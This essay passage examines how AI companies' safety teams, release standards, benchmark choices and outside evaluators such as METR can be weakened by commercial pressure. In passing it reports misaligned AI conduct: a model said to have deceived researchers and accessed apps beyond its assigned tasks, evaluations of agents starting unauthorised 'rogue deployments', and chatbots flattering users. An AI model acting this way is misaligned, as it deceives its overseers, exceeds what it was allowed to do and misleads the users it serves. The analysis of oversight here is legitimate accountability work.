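*Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes a third option. Benton left Anthropic shortly before Coxon did to join METR, which evaluates AI companies' systems from outside. He wrote that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety, and that many of his former colleagues felt trapped because less careful people would replace them if they stopped, but they might take part in enormous harm if they continued. He thought outside checks could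 change those incentives.

Whether a researcher should stay or leave depends mostly on what the job allows. A researcher who can stop a bad release, or who writes the rules that a model learns from, gives up a lot by leaving. One whose reports managers read and then ignore gives up less, and by staying may even help the company look more careful than it is. Leaving can also draw attention to a problem. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #81* that public attention to AI risk surged after Coxon's post. But an employee can resign only once, and afterwards knows less and less about what the company is doing.

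### What gives an internal measure force

The most important feature of an ethics board or team is the power to block a release. A team with this power can make product managers justify a release, rather than having to persuade them to stop it. The power has to cover ordinary faults, such as flattery, as well as catastrophic ones. It also has to cover changes to the reward signals, because it is easier to fix a signal before training than to cancel a finished model. If the team never uses its veto, engineers may be fixing problems early to avoid it, or the company may be appointing people who never say no.

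Employees who object also need protection. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024, he was prepared to lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth rather than sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped that condition for former employees the next month, after journalists exposed it. A California law that took effect in January 2026 forbids developers of the most advanced models from punishing safety staff who report a catastrophic danger, and requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

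That law defines a catastrophic risk by harms such as a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. If an engineer discovered that a team had weakened an honesty signal to sell more subscriptions, the problem would probably not meet this definition. The engineer might have to rely on the general protection for employees who report a suspected breach of the law, and would have to work out whether a model's flattery is illegal. A company could close this gap by promising not to punish anyone who reports a departure from its published specification.

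A safety team should have a budget that the head of product can't cut, including a guaranteed amount of computing power, which OpenAI's superalignment team apparently never received. Product leaders also shouldn't control the careers of safety staff. If a product manager decides on a tester's promotion, or if both earn bonuses for reaching the same growth target, the tester has a reason to keep quiet even with a formal veto. However, a team so separate that it never works with the engineers may find out about a change too late to influence it.

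Finally, the company should publish its reasons when it overrules an objection. It could leave out details that would help criminals or competitors and still report what the team objected to, who made the decision and on what evidence. Staff would then know that if the company put usage figures ahead of their doubts, the public would find out. After a few years, outsiders could also check whether the company overrules its safety team more often when the team's advice would cost it money.

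## How safety tests and release standards get bent

Even a safety team with the power to block a release needs a standard to apply, and the company usually writes that standard and chooses the tests. It can bend either one without faking a result, by choosing a test that any stronger model would pass, publishing only the best score, leaving a known harm untested, or rewriting a rule that a model is about to break. Each of these choices can also have an innocent explanation.

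### Safety tests that stronger models pass anyway

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines whether common safety tests measure safety or mostly measure how capable a model is. The title refers to presenting ordinary gains in ability as progress on safety.

They took the results of 26 chatbots on 12 tests of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and converted them to a common scale. They then gave each model a single ability score:

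aᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼzᵢⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is model i's result on test j, and wⱼ is that test's weight. The weights come from principal component analysis, which finds the combination of results on which the models differ most. This one score captured about 71% of the variation in the results.

The researchers then ranked the models by ability and by score on each safety test, and measured how well the two rankings matched. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. The researchers counted a correlation below 40% as low. For comparison, the average correlation between two tests of general ability was 67.5%.

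| What the test is supposed to measure | Test | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising what is right in everyday situations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Avoiding social stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
| Resisting users' tricks for getting harmful answers | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
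| Not repeating the answer a user wants | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety tests correlated closely with models' general ability. A company that relied on ETHICS and TruthfulQA could train a bigger model, report progress on both, and release a chatbot that flatters people more than the last one. ETHICS checks whether a model can identify the right thing to do, but a model that does this very well can still tell users what they want to hear.

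The choice of formula can have the same effect. One part of honesty is calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A popular measure, the Brier score, combines calibration with accuracy. In a simple case, where a model always claims the same confidence c and is right a share p of the time, it comes to:

Brier score = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

A lower Brier score is better. A model that reports 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.24. A model that reports 95% confidence but is right only 85% of the time is overconfident, yet it gets a better score of about 0.14 because it is right more often. In Ren and colleagues' data, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with only 20.1% for a measure based on calibration error alone.

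BBQ, a test of social bias, includes ambiguous questions that can lead a model to rely on a stereotype and, for comparison, versions with enough information to answer correctly. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting results on the comparison questions as a safety measure, although the test's creators had made clear what those questions were for. Results on the comparison questions had a 76.8% correlation with ability, against −37.3% for the ambiguous questions.

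A high correlation undermines the claim that a better score shows special care about safety, but the test can still be useful. If stronger models repeat fewer misconceptions, their users benefit. The correlation might also be lower among the leading models, because the models in the study ranged from very small to fairly large, and such a wide range tends to produce high correlations. The researchers also point out that a low correlation doesn't prove that a test is good.

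Several of the same researchers later built MASK, a 2025 test that separates honesty from accuracy. It records a model's answer to a neutral question, then checks whether the model contradicts that answer under pressure to lie. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. More capable models are not always more sycophantic, though. GPT-5 was more capable than GPT-4o and less validating, after OpenAI had worked on the problem.

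Ren and colleagues blame safetywashing on public relations, researchers' desire for grants, and the habit of counting anything a safety team publishes as safety research. Most safetywashing is therefore closer to ethics washing than to ethics capture. It becomes capture if a company chooses a safety test as its release standard because ordinary product work will be enough to pass it.

### Publishing the best of many versions

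Chatbot Arena is a public website where people ask two anonymous chatbots a question and vote for the answer they prefer. It turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which also underlies most reward models. Companies advertise their rankings, and Ren and colleagues treat the site as a test of alignment with human preferences.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena let a small group of favoured companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they chose. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. In the paper's simulations, choosing the best of ten versions raised the top score by about 100 points. The researchers also entered several private versions of their own models and found that a company could gain an advantage even from identical or nearly identical versions.

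A model that gains 100 points should win about 64% of its contests with a rival it would otherwise have equaled. Some of the gain is luck, because the highest of ten noisy scores is usually too high. But the effect of luck shrinks as votes accumulate, and with ten identical versions and 3,000 votes for each, it would add only about ten points to the best score. For a gain of 100 points, voters would have to like some versions much more than others.

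The site's operators replied that any company could submit more models, and that those submitting fewer were not treated unfairly. They also said that testing before release helps companies find the version people like best, and that showing scores for models the public can't use makes no sense. This is a fair defence of the site as a measure of popularity. New votes after a release would also remove most of the luck.

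They wouldn't remove the effect of choosing by popularity, which is the larger ethical problem. People often prefer flattery, so a company that enters 27 versions and keeps the favourite may well keep one that flatters. OpenAI did much the same in April 2025, when it chose the version of GPT-4o that trial users liked best. If the company then cites its ranking as evidence of alignment, it is citing the same measure it used to choose the version.

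A leaderboard may rank a different version of a model from the one the company releases. In April 2025, an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had tuned for conversation took second place on Chatbot Arena. The version that Meta released for anyone to download ranked about 32nd when the site tested it. The site's operators said that Meta had not interpreted their policy as they expected, and they tightened the rules.

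Meta had a commercial interest in a high ranking. Whether testing 27 versions was ethics capture depends on what Meta had promised. A company that says only that people like its chatbot hasn't compromised an ethical aim by doing this. But readers can't interpret a score without knowing how many versions were tested.

### Harms that the release standard leaves out

A company can test for a harm regularly without having a rule that stops a release over it. In April 2025, OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company also removed persuasion from the risks that could hold back a model.

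The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities. Under the first version, from 2023, OpenAI rated persuasion as one of the risks, and it could release a model only if every risk was medium or lower after safeguards. It rated GPT-4o medium for persuasion. *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, published on 15 April 2025, kept biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement as tracked risks and moved persuasion out of the framework.

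OpenAI said its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) now covered only risks that were plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to reverse. The framework counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI planned to deal with persuasion through its Model Spec, limits on political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

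Fortune (2025) reports the objection that OpenAI had made mandatory disinformation testing voluntary. It also notes that persuasion isn't always dangerous, since researchers at Cornell and MIT found that talking with a chatbot could lead people to question conspiracy theories. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz rejected OpenAI's explanation. He accepted that society would have to respond to many of the problems of persuasion, but didn't think that excused the company.

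There is little here to suggest that OpenAI had a commercial motive for leaving persuasion out. Its criteria are reasonable for a policy about mass casualties, and Anthropic's policy at the time did the same, because the company thought the subject was not well enough understood. OpenAI had also not reported a model that exceeded the old limit on persuasion, so the limit was not blocking any obvious product.

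The change still matters because the alternatives were weak. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but nine days after publishing the new framework, OpenAI began releasing an update that broke that rule. No test enforced the rule, so it couldn't stop the release. The café owner's loss would never meet the framework's definition of severe harm, and neither would a million similar losses spread over several years, unless somebody added them up.

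### Rewriting the standard because of a rival

In the same revision, OpenAI added that if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and assess that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", which presumably means more protective than the rival's.

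Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, was among the critics of this clause. Its weakest part is the condition about overall risk. Once a rival has released a dangerous system, a second one may add little risk, so the worse the rival behaves, the easier the condition is to meet. Another company could then cite OpenAI's lower safeguards to justify lowering its own.

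OpenAI's promise to announce any adjustment is a safeguard, because outsiders would know that it had used the clause. But OpenAI would judge whether the conditions for using it had been met. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders can reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026 to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to what its models can do. In the first version, published in 2023, the company promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) said that if a model in training became too capable for the company's existing security, "we will pause training".

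Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the stricter industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call this the policy's most significant update so far.

| Situation | Policy of May 2025 | Policy of February 2026 |
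|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model | Pause if the required security is missing | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or the lead is gone |
| All relevant rivals have strong safeguards | Same duty to pause | Match or exceed their safeguards, and delay until able to |
| A rival is close behind and has weak safeguards | Same duty, but Anthropic might lower the required safeguards | No duty to delay |

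Anthropic's old promise to stop depended partly on what its competitors did. In a footnote to the 2025 policy, the company wrote that if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protections, or was about to, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate.

But the new policy goes further than the footnote by allowing Anthropic, in a close race with a careless rival, to train and release a model without a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic must publish its reasoning, and if that reasoning relies heavily on the risks other companies are already creating, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it. Anthropic has also promised to maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons.

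Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Models passed the quick biology tests, for example, but longer laboratory studies were inconclusive and finished only after more powerful models had arrived. Governments had done less than it had hoped. Some of the planned safeguards, including security against the most capable state attackers, might be impossible for one company. Anthropic said it could have solved this by defining the higher standards so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

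The central argument is that if Anthropic stopped while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the strongest models. The company acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz discusses a Wall Street Journal headline that Anthropic had dialled back its safety commitments. He thought it left out a lot but was not wrong. He reported that many informed outsiders believed Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no AI company's promises were worth anything. According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that its decision to change the commitments reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

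Anthropic had stated an aim and loosened its enforcement, so the first two questions in the working definition of ethics capture have clear answers. The third is difficult because the company's argument about careless rivals and its commercial interest are both reasons to continue. A non-profit laboratory could make the same argument, but Anthropic would also lose revenue by pausing. The best test would be a period in which Anthropic had a clear lead. Its argument about rivals would no longer apply, and it has promised to delay in that situation if it can't show that the risk is contained.

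### Moving a threshold as models approach it

Anthropic also changed the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In 2025, a model reached the lower of two thresholds if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. According to the policy's update notes (Anthropic, 2026), the company decided on 10 February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and involved more subjective judgments than it would like.

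Two weeks later Anthropic replaced that threshold. To cross the new one, a model would have to be able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. In April Anthropic clarified that this meant progress in what AI can do overall, not the productivity of researchers. In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it added that a model would not cross the threshold if overall progress stayed constant or slowed, even if progress was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI.

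Suppose AI triples what Anthropic's researchers get done, but a chip shortage slows everything else, so progress continues at the same pace. The model has not crossed the threshold under the July version, but it might have under the old one if it could do an entry-level researcher's job.

Anthropic says the threshold is meant to identify the start of dramatic self-improvement and has been hard to define. That is plausible, since the number of jobs a model could do is only an indirect sign of how fast AI will improve. The company also still has to report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work, a main concern at the lower threshold. The revisions came close together as models approached the old limit, but that is also when a company would discover that the limit was badly defined.

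Not all the changes weakened the policy. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. In July the company required itself to disclose when it had removed material from a public report. But it also now promised to show the complete report to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance.

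### When the standard stopped a release

The case against company standards is weaker because they can require companies to do safety work. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to build better filters, which it put into use in May 2025, against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. The company is describing its own success, but it did have to build the filters.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached the highest danger level for cyberattacks. Under its framework, OpenAI must halt further development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards.

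On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the company's response to this and to a separate security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, as was much of the work on Astra that did not yet meet new security standards. Monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered. OpenAI wrote that the new standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

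Some Astra training continued under the new rules. That is consistent with the framework if those rules were adequate safeguards, which was again OpenAI's decision. The company launched GPT-6 Astra in September.

OpenAI then shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October and was expected to be much better at working without human help. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model, which "didn’t quite meet the bar" for safety. The model failed alignment tests. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that it had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks.

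OpenAI had a more capable product nearly ready in a very competitive market and didn't release it, which is good evidence that a release standard can stop a company from releasing a product. The company said in a November statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*, that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is weaker evidence of how it would handle harms that customers like. Businesses don't want an assistant that deceives them and opens apps without permission, so OpenAI had commercial reasons to hold the model back too. It was also already selling GPT-6 Astra and soon had a replacement in GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. A harder test would be a model that was safe from hackers and obeyed instructions, but kept millions of people coming back by flattering them. OpenAI promised after April 2025 that such a fault could block a launch,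 but this decision doesn't show whether it would.

### Telling a justified revision from a convenient one

Companies should revise their standards, because nobody in 2023 knew exactly what models would be able to do in 2026. A company that kept a useless test just to look consistent would waste effort that could go into a better one. A revision may be correct even if it also helps the company.

The stated reason is a better guide than the timing, because readers can check whether it supports the change. Anthropic's difficulty in measuring its thresholds is a reason to develop better tests or leave a wider margin of safety, not to drop a duty to pause. The argument about careless rivals does support dropping it, but only when such a rival is close. Anthropic could have kept the duty and relied on its old footnote until that happened. It would presumably reply that changing the policy in advance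 is more honest than invoking an exception in the middle of a race, and that argument has some merit.

What replaces a rule also matters. OpenAI's decision to move persuasion out of its framework would have been easier to defend if the company had named another test that could block a release. Anthropic replaced part of its duty to pause with detailed reports and, in some circumstances, outside review. These give the public more information, but they don't require the company to pause.

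Anthropic makes it fairly easy to compare versions of its policy by keeping the old ones online, mostly with the changes marked. Companies could go further and judge each new model by the previous standard as well as the current one. Readers could then see whether a revision had allowed a release that the previous standard would have blocked.

The same approach works for tests. A company could state how many versions it tried before publishing a score. It could also report how closely a safety test tracks general ability, as Ren and colleagues recommend, and commit to applying any looser standard only to models whose training starts after the change. Engineers could still fix a badly written rule, but the company couldn't use the fix to release the model that had just failed.

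## Independent evaluators and what protects their independence

Even if a company keeps every old version of its release standard online, outsiders can only guess why it changed a rule. An independent evaluator, an outside body that tests the company's models or reviews its safety claims, could find out, but it would need access to the relevant records and the freedom to publish an answer the company dislikes.

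### What an evaluator would have to see

An evaluator that has only the finished model can detect flattery but not ethics capture. Suppose the model praises 200 of a thousand bad café plans. The cause could be a weight of 0.2 on user approval in the reward, annotators who overlooked the rent in such plans, or habits the model picked up from its original training text. Only the approval weight has an obvious commercial use, but the answers would look the same in every case, so the evaluator needs the company's records to tell the causes apart.

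| Record | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Rating guidelines, including old versions | Whether the company loosened a criterion, and when |
| Gold labels, the reasons for them, and annotators' first answers | Whether the company overruled most of its annotators, and on what grounds |
| Reward signals, with their weights and scales | How much extra approval makes up for a loss of candour |
| A/B test results for every candidate version | Whether the company passed over a more candid version because fewer users came back to it |
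| Release decisions, with any objections | What the decision-makers knew and what reasons they gave |

The guidelines, labels and weights would show whether the company had distorted a criterion. To find out why, the evaluator would also need the test results and the record of the decision.

Evaluators now look mostly at other things. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the non-profit evaluator METR was given access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including the raw reasoning the models write before they answer. The companies also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wanted to know whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it very hard to stop.

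Anthropic's own reporting has a similar focus. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* describes the company's 186-page August 2026 risk report as covering three threats: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, AI that automates AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. A model could pass every test for these threats and still advise the café owner to sign the lease.

A small number of evaluators can reasonably start with harms that could kill thousands of people, but this leaves feedback training largely unexamined by outsiders. That may change at Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 that embedded evaluators would help assess "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models. Evaluators with that access could in principle read the reward weights.

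### How a company can influence its reviewers

A reviewer that the company chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, because it may lose the next contract if its report is harsh. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

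METR has removed most of this problem. According to its own description of its funding, it runs on donations, has never accepted funding from AI companies, and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. It does use a large amount of free computing access from the companies. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in new commitments from donors, so it could probably keep operating if it offended a company.

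METR can't do its work without access, which the companies control. It was unusually frank in the *Frontier Risk Report* about depending on good relationships with companies, and wrote that this affected both the design of the exercise and smaller judgments. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

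Any company could withdraw from the exercise silently, for any reason, until it had approved the use of its non-public information. This was a more serious concession than leaving out claims that can't be defended, which is ordinary care. Readers know that four companies took part, but not whether any others withdrew. If companies with embarrassing evidence are the most likely to withdraw, the published results will make the industry look better than it is.

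Personal ties are harder to measure. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit, that METR is too small, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. People also move between AI companies and evaluators, as Joe Benton did when he left Anthropic's safety team to join METR. Such moves can help evaluators, since someone who has trained a model knows where to look for trouble. Waiting periods before people review a former employer or join a company they have reviewed would keep some of that benefit and reduce the conflict of interest.

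After the review, a company can also influence what the public learns. The four companies in METR's exercise had no right to block the report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements, but they could remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the removed information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

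### Influence on the public rules

Governments could set the terms of outside review instead of leaving them to the companies. But companies influence governments too, which is what the term "regulatory capture" originally described.

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) asked experts how industry influences AI policy in the United States for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* They held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in January and February 2024 with people from government, universities and civil society. They did not approach anyone then affiliated with a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed the experts a table of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most.

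| Channel | Interviews that identified it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: deciding which problems and solutions get discussed | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing information: withholding some facts and promoting others | 9 |
| The status of technical experts and executives | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

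The sample is small, and people may name a channel more readily after seeing it in a table, but the interviews still help explain how influence works. Wei and colleagues count it as agenda-setting when companies choose the measures of harm and safety. One AI ethics researcher complained that these measures were often misleading substitutes for the harms themselves. A former congressional staffer compared arguing with companies over technical details to arguing with the military about its own statistics. An auditor who uses only the company's tests would be in the same position.

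Most of the experts did not think American AI policy had already been captured, but many worried about the industry's influence. They mainly feared weak rules or none. Only three discussed the older worry that large companies would use strict rules to shut out competitors.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues are much more alarmed in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026). They sorted the ways companies influence regulation into 27 mechanisms in five categories, then looked for them in 100 news articles, 75 of them from Reuters. They found 249 instances. The most common involved influencing public debate and knowledge, or evading antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law and interpreting it contentiously. The usual justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires light regulation. The researchers want policymakers to treat the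 situation as an emergency.

Birhane and colleagues' numbers can't establish that capture is an emergency, and they partly acknowledge this when they say their study doesn't measure how much capture occurs. News articles are also more likely to cover a company that fights a rule than one that quietly complies. Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Wei and colleagues call something capture only if industry influence produces a policy against the public interest, while Birhane and colleagues count the mechanisms that could produce such a policy.

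Both studies suggest looking beyond whether a law requires an outside evaluator for audits. Companies can easily accept such a law if they choose the evaluator, supply the tests and edit the report.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence about how to protect auditors' independence comes from pollution audits of factories. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit yearly reports from outside auditors. The plants hired and paid the auditors. The scheme had some safeguards on paper: auditors needed a new certificate every two years, couldn't audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports.

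These rules did little good. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than a proper one would usually have cost, so many auditors presumably weren't taking all the readings. Duflo and colleagues found that auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. An independent agency's measurements of the same pollutants at the same places showed that 29% of audits had falsely reported a reading as within the limit.

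The researchers worked with the state regulator to test a different system on 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 of them, a figure given by the research funder 3ie, and left the rest under the old rules. They made four changes for the chosen plants:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, set in advance and high enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
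- An independent agency made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their readings were.

False reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Average pollution from the plants also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit, so honest reports put those plants at the greatest risk.

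Some auditors worked for both kinds of plant at the same time and reported more truthfully where the new rules applied, so better auditors don't explain the improvement. This suggests that reviewers of AI systems who are too accommodating under one contract might do well under another.

The researchers introduced the four changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed, although they have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments helped separately. A company that adopted only the central fund, for example, couldn't assume it would get the same result.

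Some of this should carry over to AI, because the conflict of interest is the same and many training records are easier to re-check than factory emissions, which vary from day to day. For example, an auditor can read the weight on a reward signal from a configuration file. But the company could show the auditor a false file, so someone would have to secure the records beforehand.

Finding an AI equivalent of the pollution reading is harder. An agency can measure smoke with an instrument, but people can reasonably disagree about whether a model's reply is encouraging or flattering. The field also has only a handful of leading companies, so an auditor assigned to one at random may already know many of the people on its safety team.

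The largest difference is that Gujarat had a regulator that could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity. The plants presumably reduced pollution because they expected the regulator to act on the more reliable reports. If nobody can act on an AI audit, assigning auditors at random and paying them from a central fund might make the reports honest without changing how AI companies behave.

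### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving METR staff access similar to an employee's. Six METR employees got company equipment, desks and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that they can publish their conclusions without an Anthropic veto.

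Anthropic wrote that evaluators need expertise and independence, and shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. It also named the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Accenture's position is very different from METR's, because in December 2025 Accenture and Anthropic announced a multi-year partnership to bring Claude to business customers. This gives Accenture a commercial interest in Claude's reputation. Accenture may still do competent work, but Anthropic could have chosen an evaluator without that conflict.

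METR's access had already produced a substantial investigation. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, held about 15 interviews, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Their work was equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks.

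*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) gives METR's best estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

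The rules for these redactions were better than those in METR's exercise with the four companies. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, but METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether a finding depended heavily on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much to take on trust, but they still can't check the estimate.

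These redactions have a serious purpose, since helping competitors speed up could make AI more dangerous. But Anthropic also describes training information in general as commercially sensitive. If the same rules applied to an audit of feedback training, the company could redact how much weight the training gives to user approval, and the public would learn only that the auditor had seen something important.

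#### Where METR disagreed

METR has been willing to criticize the work it reviews. In May 2026, it concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its argument about the risk of automated AI research. METR (2026) then published an updated review alongside the original, so outsiders can see what METR changed. The updated review described the changes METR expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

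On 20 October, METR reviewed the August report's section on misalignment. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a strong argument for giving evaluators private access, because someone who read only the public report would have overestimated the monitoring.

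The November dispute was about the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic told the public with what it told METR. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. It told METR that its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but that an overall speedup of more than two times seemed plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers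 more.

A figure just under a limit resembles the Gujarat results, but one such figure proves nothing, and Duflo and colleagues had hundreds of plants to compare. Anthropic also gave METR the less convenient wording. Still, the public version omitted an uncertainty that mattered for the threshold, and readers found out only because METR had both versions. On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what current models had done. METR's review may have influenced the decision, but the timing alone doesn't show that it did.

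These reviews show that an evaluator can contradict a company that controls its access, but not how it would treat a finding that threatened revenue, such as a reward signal that made a popular chatbot flatter people. In both the October and November reviews of the August report, METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion about the level of risk, so it didn't call for Anthropic to withdraw a product.

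### What laws and agreements require

Government institutes such as Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, are publicly funded, so they don't depend on companies for money. In late 2024 these two jointly tested Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published reports. The tests focused on abilities in areas such as hacking, biology and software development. The companies gave access under voluntary agreements, so a company that disliked the institutes' work could stop cooperating, as it could with METR.

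The European Union asks for more in the code of practice it published in July 2025, which helps companies show they comply with its AI Act. Companies that sign the safety chapter promise to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their most advanced models for serious risks. They can skip this if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they have looked properly for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The company picks the evaluator and reports to the EU's AI Office, while the public may get only a summary.

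Harmful manipulation is one of the four risks that signatories must always consider, so the code comes closer to addressing ethics capture than most catastrophic-risk policies do. But the definition concerns the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour across large populations or among important decision-makers, and an evaluator might not think it covers a chatbot that has merely learned to please café owners. Birhane and colleagues complain that the code became weaker with each draft until protections for human rights were optional.

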